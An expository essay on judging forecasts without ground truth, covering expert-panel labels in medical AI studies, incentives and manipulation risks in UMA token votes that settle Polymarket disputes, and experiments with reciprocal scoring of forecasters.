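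Discussion suits errors like these because a specialist who has noticed a faint lesion can point to it, and the others can look again. In a vote, the other two would outvote that specialist. But the specialists had also drawn the boundaries between grades in different places, and many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. Someone forecasting their final grades would have had to predict those definitions as well as the state of each retina.

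The choice of labels also affected how good the AI system appeared to be. Krause and colleagues scored its detection of mild or worse disease by the chance that it would rank a random diseased image above a random healthy one. When they gave it sharper images, its score rose by only about 0.01 against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the discussed grades. This is probably because the sharper images let the system find small lesions the majority had overlooked, which the majority labels counted as false alarms.

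Scoring reports against the majority vote gives a reporter who sees more than the voters a reason to hide what they see. The original majority recognised disease in 255 of the 335 images whose final grade was mild or worse. Suppose a reporter knows only that an image's final grade will be mild or worse. If a Brier score compares the report with the vote, the best report is 255/335, or 0.76, instead of 1.

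Discussion takes a lot of specialists' time, so Krause and colleagues used grades reached through discussion for only 3,737 images, which guided their choice of settings for the system. They trained it on about 1.7 million other images, with labels that took less time to produce.

The grades reached through discussion are still only the specialists' judgments. The three specialists discussed only images on which they had initially disagreed, so if they all made the same mistake at the start, it stayed in the answer key.

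### Errors that more judges don't remove

Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority verdict is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵
= 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942

The panel is correct about 94% of the time because a wrong verdict requires three mistakes at once, and unrelated mistakes seldom coincide.

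Now suppose a question contains a misleading cue, such as a speck of dust that looks like a lesion, and every judge who sees it has only a 30% chance of being right. The same formula, with 0.3 in place of 0.8, gives the panel a 16% chance of being right. Enlarging the panel makes matters worse:

| Number of judges | Majority right, ordinary question | Majority right, misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
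| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% |
| 11 | 99% | 8% |

A bigger panel therefore strengthens honest reporting on ordinary questions but weakens it on questions that contain the misleading cue. When a reporter is certain that a claim is true and reports 1, the expected Brier penalty on an ordinary question falls from 0.20 with one judge to 0.06 with five. If the question contains the cue, the penalty rises from 0.70 to 0.84. Voting makes the judges' mistake more predictable, so a reporter who knows about the cue can exploit that mistake more reliably.

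Averaging probabilities is gentler than voting but has a similar limit. Suppose each judge's probability is typically off by 0.2 for private reasons and by another 0.1 for a reason they all share, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The typical error of the average of n judges is then

√(0.1² + 0.2²/n)

This gives 0.22 for one judge and 0.13 for five, and it never falls below 0.10 however many judges take part.

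Both patterns appear in the eye study. For moderate or worse disease, each of the three ophthalmologists caught about 75% of cases. A majority of them caught 84%, close to the roughly 85% expected if their misses had been independent. For mild or worse disease, each caught between 70% and 80%. Independent misses would have let a majority catch at least 78%, but it caught only 74%. The ophthalmologists seem to have overlooked many of the same faint lesions.

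*Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) reports a simulation of the same problem. The simulated experts estimated each patient's chance of disease from four imperfect tests, and the researchers used the panel's verdicts to measure the accuracy of a fifth. On average, the measurements were equally far off with two, three or ten experts. More accurate evidence helped much more than extra experts, because experts who read the same wrong test results will mostly make the same mistakes. In the study of feverish children, the share of cases without a majority diagnosis also stayed at 11% when the panel grew from three doctors to five or seven.

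An organiser who wants fewer shared errors should therefore look for judges with different training and, where possible, different evidence. In 63% of the medical studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, however, all the panel members had the same kind of expertise. Under the Council's plan, members would have come from a range of specialties and employers, but they would all have read the same background material from the organisers, so a misleading summary could have swayed every vote. Even a mixed panel can't correct a false belief that the whole field shares.

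### When the panel sees the answer it is grading

Panels usually do best when they see as much evidence as possible, except the result of the test they are grading. If they see that result, they may rely on it, and the test will then look more accurate than it is because it is partly being compared with itself. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias.

Suppose a test is right 80% of the time, and a panel that doesn't see its results is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%, so they agree in 74%. The panel's mistakes make the test look less accurate than it is, as they did in most of the simulated scenarios. If the panel instead sees the test results and adopts them in a random half of cases, agreement rises to 87%, even though the test is no more accurate and the panel's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

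Among the 318 studies, 18% gave the panel the result of the test under evaluation. One reason to do so is that the result may contain information the panel needs. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the plan for a trial of two kinds of bowel scan, warns that showing the scans to the panel could inflate their measured accuracy, while hiding them could lead to wrong diagnoses. Kellerhuis and colleagues think it is hard to predict which problem will be larger, and recommend hiding the result as the cautious choice.

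A panel can also decide twice, first without the result and then with it, to show how much the result changed the members' judgments. Only two of the 81 studies in the 2013 review did this. The METRIC researchers considered a similar procedure but judged it too laborious for a large trial.

In some studies of AI systems, the system's answer influences the answer key in less obvious ways. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers products that analyse eye images, notes that some researchers used a single human grader and rechecked only the images on which the grader and the AI disagreed. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 images, and the recheck confirms the AI's answer on 40 of the other 100. The AI's measured agreement with the answer key rises from 90% to 94%. It could not have fallen, because nobody rechecked the 900 images, where the AI and the grader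 might have made the same mistake.

Judges can influence each other in the same way. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a 2026 comparison of AI models with doctors, relied on a senior expert for the final labels. The expert first saw three colleagues' labels, then matched their majority in all 115 treated cases, including 45 in which one colleague had disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that this agreement does not independently confirm the majority's labels.

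Another 2026 study, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, had experts label images in separate steps. Three retina specialists first labelled each image without seeing the AI's output. They then saw each other's labels and reconsidered the images on which they differed. A senior ophthalmologist settled any remaining disagreements.

Hiding the AI's answer from a judge has limited value if the judge also sees less evidence. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum-disease specialists worked from complete charts and X-rays without seeing the AI's answers. They disagreed on twelve cases, settled five through discussion, and left seven to a third specialist. For privacy reasons, the third specialist could read only the short summaries given to the AI models, and so decided the hardest cases with less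 information than the first two had.

A forecasting council faces a harder version of this problem, because forecasters can offer arguments as well as probabilities, and a good argument may contain facts that the council members don't know. The members could vote before and after reading the arguments. If forecasters are scored against the first vote, they gain nothing by swaying the members, but that vote leaves out any facts that only the forecasters knew. The second vote can take those facts into account, but scoring against it restores the incentive to persuade the members.

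## Token-holder votes that settle prediction markets

On some prediction markets, the token holders who vote on a verdict can also bet on it. They can therefore profit from choosing one verdict over another, which a doctor on a diagnostic panel usually can't.

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if a claim turns out true and nothing if false. A price of 70 cents suggests that traders think the claim is about 70% likely. When people disagree about what happened, Polymarket, a leading prediction market, lets holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA decide by vote, with each vote weighted by the number of tokens the holder has deposited.

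Most of these questions have an outcome that people can look up. But the programs that hold the traders' money can't access it directly, so they pay according to the vote. A trader therefore makes money by predicting the vote, whether or not it is right.

### Augur's original reasoning

The white paper *Augur* (2015) describes an earlier market, designed to settle bets without trusting any company. Holders of its token, Reputation, deposit tokens on the answer they say is true. Those who back a losing answer forfeit their deposits. Augur destroys a fifth of the forfeited tokens and gives the rest to those who backed the final answer. Anyone can dispute a provisional answer by putting up a larger deposit, and a successful disputer earns a 40% return.

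If the deposit behind a dispute reaches 2.5% of all tokens, Augur splits into a separate version for each possible answer. Holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one version, and they can't move them back. The designers expected that traders would avoid any version whose token holders had lied, and that its tokens would become worthless as a result. Liars would then lose everything they had moved, even if they were in the majority.

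The designers used this to compare the cost of an attack with its gain. To win a split, attackers must move about half of all tokens into a false version and lose their value. At most, they could capture all the money held in Augur's open markets, plus any outside bets that follow Augur's answers. The designers allowed for outside bets worth half as much as the money in Augur. If M is the total value of the tokens and W is the money in open markets, an attack loses money as long as

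M / 2 > 1.5 × W

The tokens must therefore be worth more than three times the money in open markets. Augur adjusts its fees to aim for five times. But its designers admitted that nobody can measure the outside bets, so nobody can be certain that an attack would lose money.

Kleros, the organisation behind the film-rating trial, runs a dispute service on a similar principle. It draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its token, and jurors who vote against the majority lose part of their deposit.

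### From a proposed answer to a payout

Polymarket describes its current procedure in its documentation, and UMA's *FAQs* fill in the details of the vote:

1. Once the result seems known, anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, typically $750.
2. Other people have two hours to challenge the answer by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward.
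3. A first challenge leads to a new proposal. If someone challenges that one too, the question goes to UMA's token holders.
4. People submit evidence online for a day or two before the vote. Voters then have 24 hours to submit their votes in concealed form and another 24 hours to reveal them.
5. An answer wins if it gets the votes of at least 65% of deposited tokens. Otherwise the question goes to another round. Once an answer wins, each share that matches it pays $1.

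Voters can also decide that a proposal came too early, for example because someone named the winner before a game had ended. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in this decision.

### What voters earn

Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, voters lose 0.1% of their deposit each time they vote against the winning answer or miss a vote. UMA divides this money among those who voted for the winning answer. Holders also earn a steady return on their deposits regardless of how they vote.

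Suppose a voter has deposited tokens worth $1 million, and 80% of all deposited tokens support the winning answer. The penalties on the other 20% give each winning voter 0.025% of their deposit, or $250 in this case. The last column adds a bet on No:

| Voter's choice | Market resolves Yes | Market resolves No | Market resolves No, and the voter owns 200,000 No shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote Yes | Gains $250 | Loses $1,000 | Gains $199,000 |
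| Vote No | Loses $1,000 | Gains $250 | Gains $200,250 |

None of these amounts depends on which answer is true. Consider a voter without a bet who is 90% sure that the true answer is Yes but thinks No has a 70% chance of winning. The expected loss is $625 for voting Yes, $125 for voting No and $1,000 for not voting, so the voter does best by voting No.

UMA says that voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority". It defends this by arguing that voters can't see each other's votes in advance, so each looks for the answer that others are most likely to choose. That answer will usually be true when the facts are clear and public, but voters can also converge on an earlier ruling, or on whatever the largest holders seem to favour in the online debate. Several people told DL News that the penalties discourage voters from choosing the answer they believe.

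### When a voter has also placed a bet

The voter with 200,000 No shares has a much stronger reason to vote for a false answer. If the truth is Yes and the other voters seem likely to say so, voting No costs $1,250 compared with voting Yes. But if the No vote changes the result, it brings in about $200,000, so it is profitable on average if it has more than about a 0.6% chance of doing so.

The voter can induce this error without persuading anyone. A large holder's chance of changing the result may be well above 0.6%. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these markets, found that the five largest UMA wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest held more than 65%, enough to decide any question.

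UMA's small penalties can't deter an attack that would succeed, because the penalties would then fall on the voters who told the truth. UMA relies instead on the price of its token. Voters can't withdraw their deposits for a week, and UMA expects the token to lose most of its value if they corrupt a result. Suppose a group with $20 million in tokens could make $1 million from a false verdict. The attack would lose money if the token's price fell by more than 5%. But UMA's rules don't guarantee that the price will fall, and Liu and colleagues point out that any loss has no fixed relation to the attackers' gain.

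The threat of a price fall also does little to deter small holders, because one small vote rarely changes the result. UMA's *Known Issues*, which describes an older version of the vote, explains that if bribery makes the token collapse, holders who refused the bribe lose as much on their tokens as those who took it. An attacker could therefore win by offering each voter slightly more than twice the normal reward for honest voting, which could cost far less than buying half the tokens. UMA answers that holders would vote to raise the reward above the bribe, which might work against a public offer but wouldn't work if holders didn't know about the bribe.

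Liu and colleagues compared the cost of an attack with its possible gain in 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets. In 24 of them (under 1%), the money at stake exceeded the deposits needed to control the vote. This share may understate the risk, because the calculation counts those deposits as the cost of an attack even though UMA has no rule for confiscating them from a winning majority. But it also assumes that attackers could capture all the money in the market, which would be difficult in practice.

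Some voters bet on the questions they judge. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. In a random sample of 50 questions settled by UMA vote, Barron's (2026) found that voters had live bets on 36, and that every one of those voters chose the answer that would pay them.

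This doesn't prove that the bets changed the votes, because someone who believes the answer is No may both bet on No and vote for it. One voter who routinely does both defends the practice in *Strange Judges* (2026). He says voters without a bet spend "five minutes max" on research, while those with money at stake have a reason to find the right answer. A bet does give people a reason to do research, but it also gives them a reason to ignore evidence that they bet on the wrong side.

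### The minerals deal, a dispute over facts

In March 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, and trading reached about $7 million. Someone proposed settling it as Yes although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement, and other users challenged the proposal. According to Liu and colleagues, public evidence showed that it was too soon to settle the market. UMA's voters still chose Yes.

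Many users suspected that a large token holder had manipulated the vote. Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a Polymarket user called Tenadome, who instead blamed negligence. He said that the usual large holders had decided the vote, that they did not trade on Polymarket, and that many of them had ties to UMA's team. According to him, they ignored a clarification of the rules "to get their rewards and avoid being slashed" (fined).

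If he is right, the penalty for voting against the majority was enough to produce the false verdict, even if no voter had bet on the market. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved against expectations but refused to give refunds.

### Zelensky's suit, a dispute over wording

A much larger market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. On 24 June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket, a collared shirt and matching trousers. Trading eventually reached $237 million, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). This figure counts a share each time it changes hands, so less money than that depended on the verdict.

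DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* describes both sides. Those who wanted Yes argued that the rules asked what the media believed, and most outlets had called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit. Their opponents said the jacket was too stylised and he wore no tie. They also pointed out that he had worn a similar outfit in May, when UMA's voters had decided it was not a suit. The voters settled on No after both Yes and No proposals were challenged.

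Critics suspected that large token holders had colluded with traders. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, said he had seen no evidence of that and that manipulation would make the holders' tokens worthless.

Everyone could see photographs of what Zelensky wore, so more evidence would not have settled the argument. A trader who remembered the May ruling had good reason to expect No, whatever the newspapers wrote. The voters' verdict in the minerals case contradicted the public evidence, but it is hard to call either verdict in the suit case false without first choosing a definition of "suit". Liu and colleagues limit their analysis to questions with a clear answer, since it makes little sense to fine voters for an error when nobody can say what the right answer was.

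Augur's designers had anticipated this problem. They describe a 2006 market on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace. North Korea did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which had not given it, so the company running the market ruled that the conditions had not been met. Augur lets its voters declare an ambiguous question invalid, and every outcome then pays the same. Voters therefore don't have to choose a definition, but traders who predicted the event correctly may still lose money.

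Disputes over wording have continued. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that token holders voted in December 2025 on whether a limited release of Polymarket's own US platform counted as going "live". Traders had bet more than $59 million on the question. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent" peace.

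### Changes since 2025

After the minerals vote, Polymarket promised new systems and monitoring to prevent a repeat, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, still called the process "messy" in March 2026. Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes* quotes a trader who said that promised improvements had brought no meaningful change.

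UMA's token holders still decide disputed questions. Polymarket can publish clarifications for them to consider, but these can't change a question's basic intent. For simple bets on whether a price will go up or down, Polymarket uses an automatic feed of average prices instead of a vote.

Polymarket's documentation does not list AI models among its ways of settling questions, but researchers have tested them. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five models to settle 259 disputes using only information from before UMA's decision. The best model agreed with UMA's verdict in 89.6% of cases. This figure measures agreement with UMA rather than accuracy, since a model that reproduced the minerals verdict would count as correct. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a more limited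 role, in which AI models interpret the rules first and people decide the ambiguous cases.

Liu and colleagues would keep the vote but make lying more expensive. Their system would require enough deposits before a vote that the 65% needed to control the outcome would be worth at least as much as attackers could gain from the market. For a gain of up to $6.5 million, that means at least $10 million in deposits. After the vote, anyone could appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the deposits behind a false verdict and use them to compensate users, but the market's payout would stand. This would solve the problem of small penalties, but it depends on a reviewer whom everyone trusts, which Augur's designers had hoped to avoid.

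### How rare disputes are

Defenders of token voting reply that most questions never need it. Polymarket says 0.2% of contracts reach a UMA vote. Wen and colleagues counted 558 disputed events among 140,582 by October 2025, or about 0.4%, and not every dispute leads to a vote. A market can therefore give useful forecasts on most questions even if its voters sometimes judge badly.

A small percentage can still mean many votes and a lot of money. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) counts 2.37 million Polymarket markets up to September 2026, and 0.2% of that is about 4,700 markets. Trading in the disputed events that Wen and colleagues identified totaled $972 million.

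A lack of disputes also doesn't show that every answer was right. A trader who notices a false proposed answer but expects UMA's voters to accept it may not challenge it, because doing so would probably cost the trader $750. The false answer could then stand without a vote.

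## Reciprocal scoring, or predicting another group's forecasts

Organisers can also score forecasters against each other's forecasts instead of using a separate judge. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median (middle) forecast. People earn more the closer their prediction is to that median. The groups finish within days or weeks, so organisers can pay forecasters then, even if the question is about 2100.

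Reciprocal scoring relies on what forecasters expect of each other. Neither group needs to know more than the other, whereas a later judge would need to be better informed. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. The economist John Maynard Keynes illustrated the difficulty in the 1930s with an imagined newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest, so a reader who wants the prize ignores their own taste.

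### Three forecasters and three ways to agree

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can guess 0 without doing any work, find a figure of 100 million with a quick web search, or build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. They submit their answers without seeing each other's and win a prize only if all three match.

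They could all submit 0, all submit 100 million or all submit 500 million. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. If Bob and Charlie submit 0, Anna loses the prize by submitting 500 million, however good her model is. The organiser can't reject the lazy answers, because the organiser doesn't know that careful work leads to 500 million.

The two bad equilibria disappear if Anna always does the work and Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the tournament always does. The prize must also be worth the effort, and everyone must expect careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by submitting 500 million, so they have to do the work too. They don't need to know that Anna is the careful one, and the argument also works for a million forecasters.

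But the argument depends on a prize that everyone loses unless all the answers match. For real tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend paying each person according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. One careful person has little effect on a median. If eleven members of a twelve-person group submit 100 million and Anna submits 500 million, the median is still 100 million. A member of the other group who expects this, and cares only about the payment, does best to submit 100 million as well. It would take seven careful members to raise the median to 500 million.

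Even then, careful work may not lead to the truth. If every serious model of pandemics leaves out the same danger, careful forecasters will agree on a number that is too low, and they will all score well because their forecasts match.

### How far an expected bias moves the forecast

Forecasters may care about being right as well as about winning. Karger and colleagues include both motives in a model. A forecaster spends effort e, at a cost C(e), and obtains a clue about the true value θ. More effort gives a more precise clue. She then submits a forecast f. If f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, her utility (how well off she ends up) is

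U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α measures how much she cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for being close to the others. The model uses an average, while the tournaments use a median, which a few extreme forecasts can't distort.

Let t be her own best estimate of the truth and m her estimate of the others' average. Once she has done her research, its cost no longer affects her choice, and her expected utility is highest when

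α(f − t) + π(f − m) = 0

Solving for f gives her best forecast:

f = (αt + πm) / (α + π)

This is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to submit. The 2021 paper omits the division by α + π, so its weights don't add up to 1. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) includes the division.

Now suppose she expects the others to be off by b, so that m = t + b. Her best forecast becomes

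f = t + πb / (α + π)

For example, she may believe that a disease will kill 300,000 people but expect the others to say 200,000, which makes b equal to −100,000:

| Care for truth (α) | Prize (π) | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 225,000 |
| 1 | 9 | 210,000 |
| 0 | any prize | 200,000 |

A forecaster who cares only about the prize shifts her forecast by the full error she expects in the others' forecasts. The organiser sees 225,000 or 210,000 but knows neither α nor b, so he can't work out what she believes.

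Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes because they make forecasters work harder. As the table shows, a larger prize also moves a forecaster's best forecast further towards any error she expects from the others. Their model avoids this conflict by assuming that every forecaster's clue is unbiased and that all values of θ were equally likely beforehand. She then has no reason to expect the others to err in a particular direction, so m equals t, and her best forecast is t whatever the size of the prize. The result that forecasters report honestly therefore depends on b being zero, and the model doesn't show when that is true.

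### An experiment with questions that had answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. They recruited people through an online platform and excluded those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284 participants. About four weeks ahead, participants forecast ten numbers for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They gave five values for each question: one that they thought the result had a 5% chance of falling below, and others for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

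The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told one group that the five people with the best Brier scores against the real outcomes would win $100 each. They told another that the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had ranked in the top 2% over several forecasting tournaments. The control group entered a lottery for the same prizes, so accuracy did not affect their chance of winning. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

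The table gives each group's median error on a scale where the control group's average is 0. Lower is better. The control group's median is below 0 because a few very bad forecasters raised its average.

| Group | People | Error of the middle (50%) forecast | Error over all five values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
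| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle forecasts, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against real outcomes, and clearly better than the lottery. It also seems to have motivated people about as much as scoring against real outcomes did. The median participant spent 44 minutes on the survey under reciprocal scoring, 41 under Brier scoring and 37 in the control group.

Over all five values, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03), partly because of how accuracy was measured. The measure adds up the squared distances between the five values and the outcome, which penalises forecasters for honestly reporting a wide range. In the researchers' example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, and the temperature is 75. The squared distances add up to 1,125, but they would have added up to 125 if the forecaster had written 80 five times.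 The reciprocal group typically gave wider ranges than the Brier group on eight of the ten questions, so its worse result may not reflect worse judgment.

The prizes were also imperfect in both groups. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, warn that paying only a contest's winners encourages forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. With five prizes for more than 400 people, a bold guess may have seemed more likely to win than an honest one. Neither group was paid as the theory recommends, though this doesn't favour either group in the comparison.

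### Why a shared bias would have gone unnoticed

The experiment tested only half of the method. The researchers told the reciprocal group that the superforecasters would be scored on how well they matched one another, but actually offered the superforecasters prizes for matching the real outcomes. Participants were therefore predicting a panel with a direct incentive to be accurate, which no panel has when a question will never be answered. The instructions also told participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

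Participants had little chance to exploit the biases of the superforecaster panel because they knew almost nothing about its members. The median superforecaster expected about 75,000 new COVID-19 cases in India. The median forecast from participants trying to match the superforecasters was 122,000, close to the 118,000 from those trying to predict the actual number. Those trying to match the panel seem to have given their own best guess because they had no better way to predict its forecast.

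The experiment is most informative about cases in which b is close to zero or nobody can estimate it. Forecasters who have worked in the same field for years often know what their colleagues think and where they disagree with them. On a question about next month's oil price, past prices limit how wrong a panel can be, and the panel soon learns the answer. Forecasts about the next century have no similar check. If almost everyone in both groups of a tournament forecasts that a disease will kill 100,000 people, and it would really kill 300,000, they get perfect scores, and the one person who forecasts 300,000 gets the worst.

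### Ranking COVID-19 policies

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring for its intended purpose. They asked two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies.

The researchers asked forecasters to assume that each policy took effect at once and that everything else stayed the same. Without this instruction, a forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when the epidemic is bad. The researchers then subtracted the forecast for each policy from the forecast without it.

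The forecasters worked for two weeks, the first four days on their own and the rest with access to their teammates' arguments and their own team's median. The two teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies by deaths prevented in 2020 were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). These are some of the combined estimates:

| Policy | Deaths prevented in 2020 |
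|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and three-week stay-at-home order together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The estimates are sensible in at least one respect. Forecasters estimated 16,500 for free masks alone, which brings the sum of the separate estimates for the three policies in the top row to 64,750. They gave the combination a smaller effect, as they should if masks matter less when people stay at home.

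Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both drew on published epidemic models, medical papers and news stories, and their members had similar forecasting backgrounds.

Karger and colleagues therefore compared the ranking with later research. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that bans on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools. Both findings fit the forecasts. Two other studies found relatively weak evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters had also ranked near the bottom. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states adopted.

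That reply is reasonable, but differences in definition could just as easily explain away a match. The later studies, like the estimates of vaccine deaths, are verdicts, not outcomes. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis of the tournament.

The forecasts of total deaths can be tested more strictly, because the actual numbers became known. The median forecast was about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The median forecaster had given deaths for all of 2021 a 95% chance of staying below 300,000.

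A ranking of policies can still be right despite an error like this, since all the estimates may be too low. But the payments depended on the other team's median, so forecasters lost nothing by sharing the error. Someone who expected 300,000 deaths in 2021, and correctly guessed that most forecasters expected far fewer, would have earned more by reporting a lower number.

### Four worries and what the designers propose

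Karger and colleagues discuss four ways forecasters might depart from honest work. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at 15%.

Forecasters who think the other group is too optimistic about pandemics may report a lower risk than they believe, to match that group's forecasts. To prevent this, the designers recruit people with records so strong that nobody expects them to be biased. Superforecasters had proved well calibrated on a wide range of questions in several large tournaments. Even so, four of the 19 survey respondents gave expected bias in the other group as a reason for departing from their own beliefs. A good record on questions that resolve within a year is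 also limited evidence of how well someone forecasts questions that won't resolve for eighty years.

**Private information.** A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language scores better by ignoring it if she thinks the other group has missed it. To make such misses less likely, the designers propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With teams of twelve, as in the COVID-19 tournament, the chance is 28%. Whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the team's median forecast.

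Private research can create the same problem without any single decisive article. Suppose public sources suggest 200,000 deaths, and a forecaster's own research suggests 400,000. She gives the two equal weight and believes 300,000. She expects the others' research to suggest 300,000 on average, but they will also give half the weight to the public figure, so she expects them to believe 250,000. If she cares only about the prize, 250,000 is a better number to submit than 300,000. If the others reason the same way, they will also submit numbers closer to 200,000, so she should go lower still. The only stable result is that everyone submits the public figure. Karger and colleagues cite a related result by Waggoner and Chen, who found that paying two people for giving similar answers elicits what they know in common. The designers' own model avoids this problem because it has no public starting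 figure.

Forecasters may do as little work as possible. The designers suggest choosing people who value their reputation among teammates, requiring regular contributions to discussions, and holding contests in which outside judges rate written explanations. These contests need the separate judges that reciprocal scoring was meant to avoid, although explanations may be easier to judge than answers.

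All seven survey respondents who sometimes departed from their beliefs said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. The platform displayed that median, so they could copy it without effort, and reputation may not prevent this. Hiding the median until the end would remove the shortcut but make it harder for teammates to see where they disagree.

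Friends on different teams can collude by agreeing on their answers in advance and skipping the research. The designers would keep team membership anonymous, monitor how forecasters reason, and use more than two teams. They would also consider scoring people against randomly chosen members of other teams, so that no pair of friends could be sure of benefiting.

Anonymity and monitoring can prevent explicit collusion, but people can still predict a bias that a whole profession shares. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions, and say the problem is worst for questions about policies that nobody will carry out as described.

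### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Ezra Karger is research director, used reciprocal scoring in a larger tournament from June to October 2022. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of disasters from sources such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The organisers applied reciprocal scoring to forecasts for years after 2030.

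The organisers also changed the method. Rose Hadshar explains, in an account of the AI forecasts written with the Institute, that participants gave their own probabilities and separately predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. The reciprocal score depended on the accuracy of those predictions. Separating the two answers removes the reason to adjust one's own forecast towards other people's. But the score then doesn't directly reward an honest forecast, so the organisers had to rely on participants' interest in the subject and on prizes for good written arguments.

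The two groups disagreed widely, especially about AI. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 of each group and of the 20% of its members with the best reciprocal scores. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Group | AI catastrophe | Human extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 1.82% | 0.088% |
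| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 3% | 0.24% |

The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts were therefore less worried about AI. Hadshar cites evidence that people who are good at reciprocal scoring also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions. If they are also more accurate over decades, the lower estimates deserve more weight, but nobody can yet tell whether they are.

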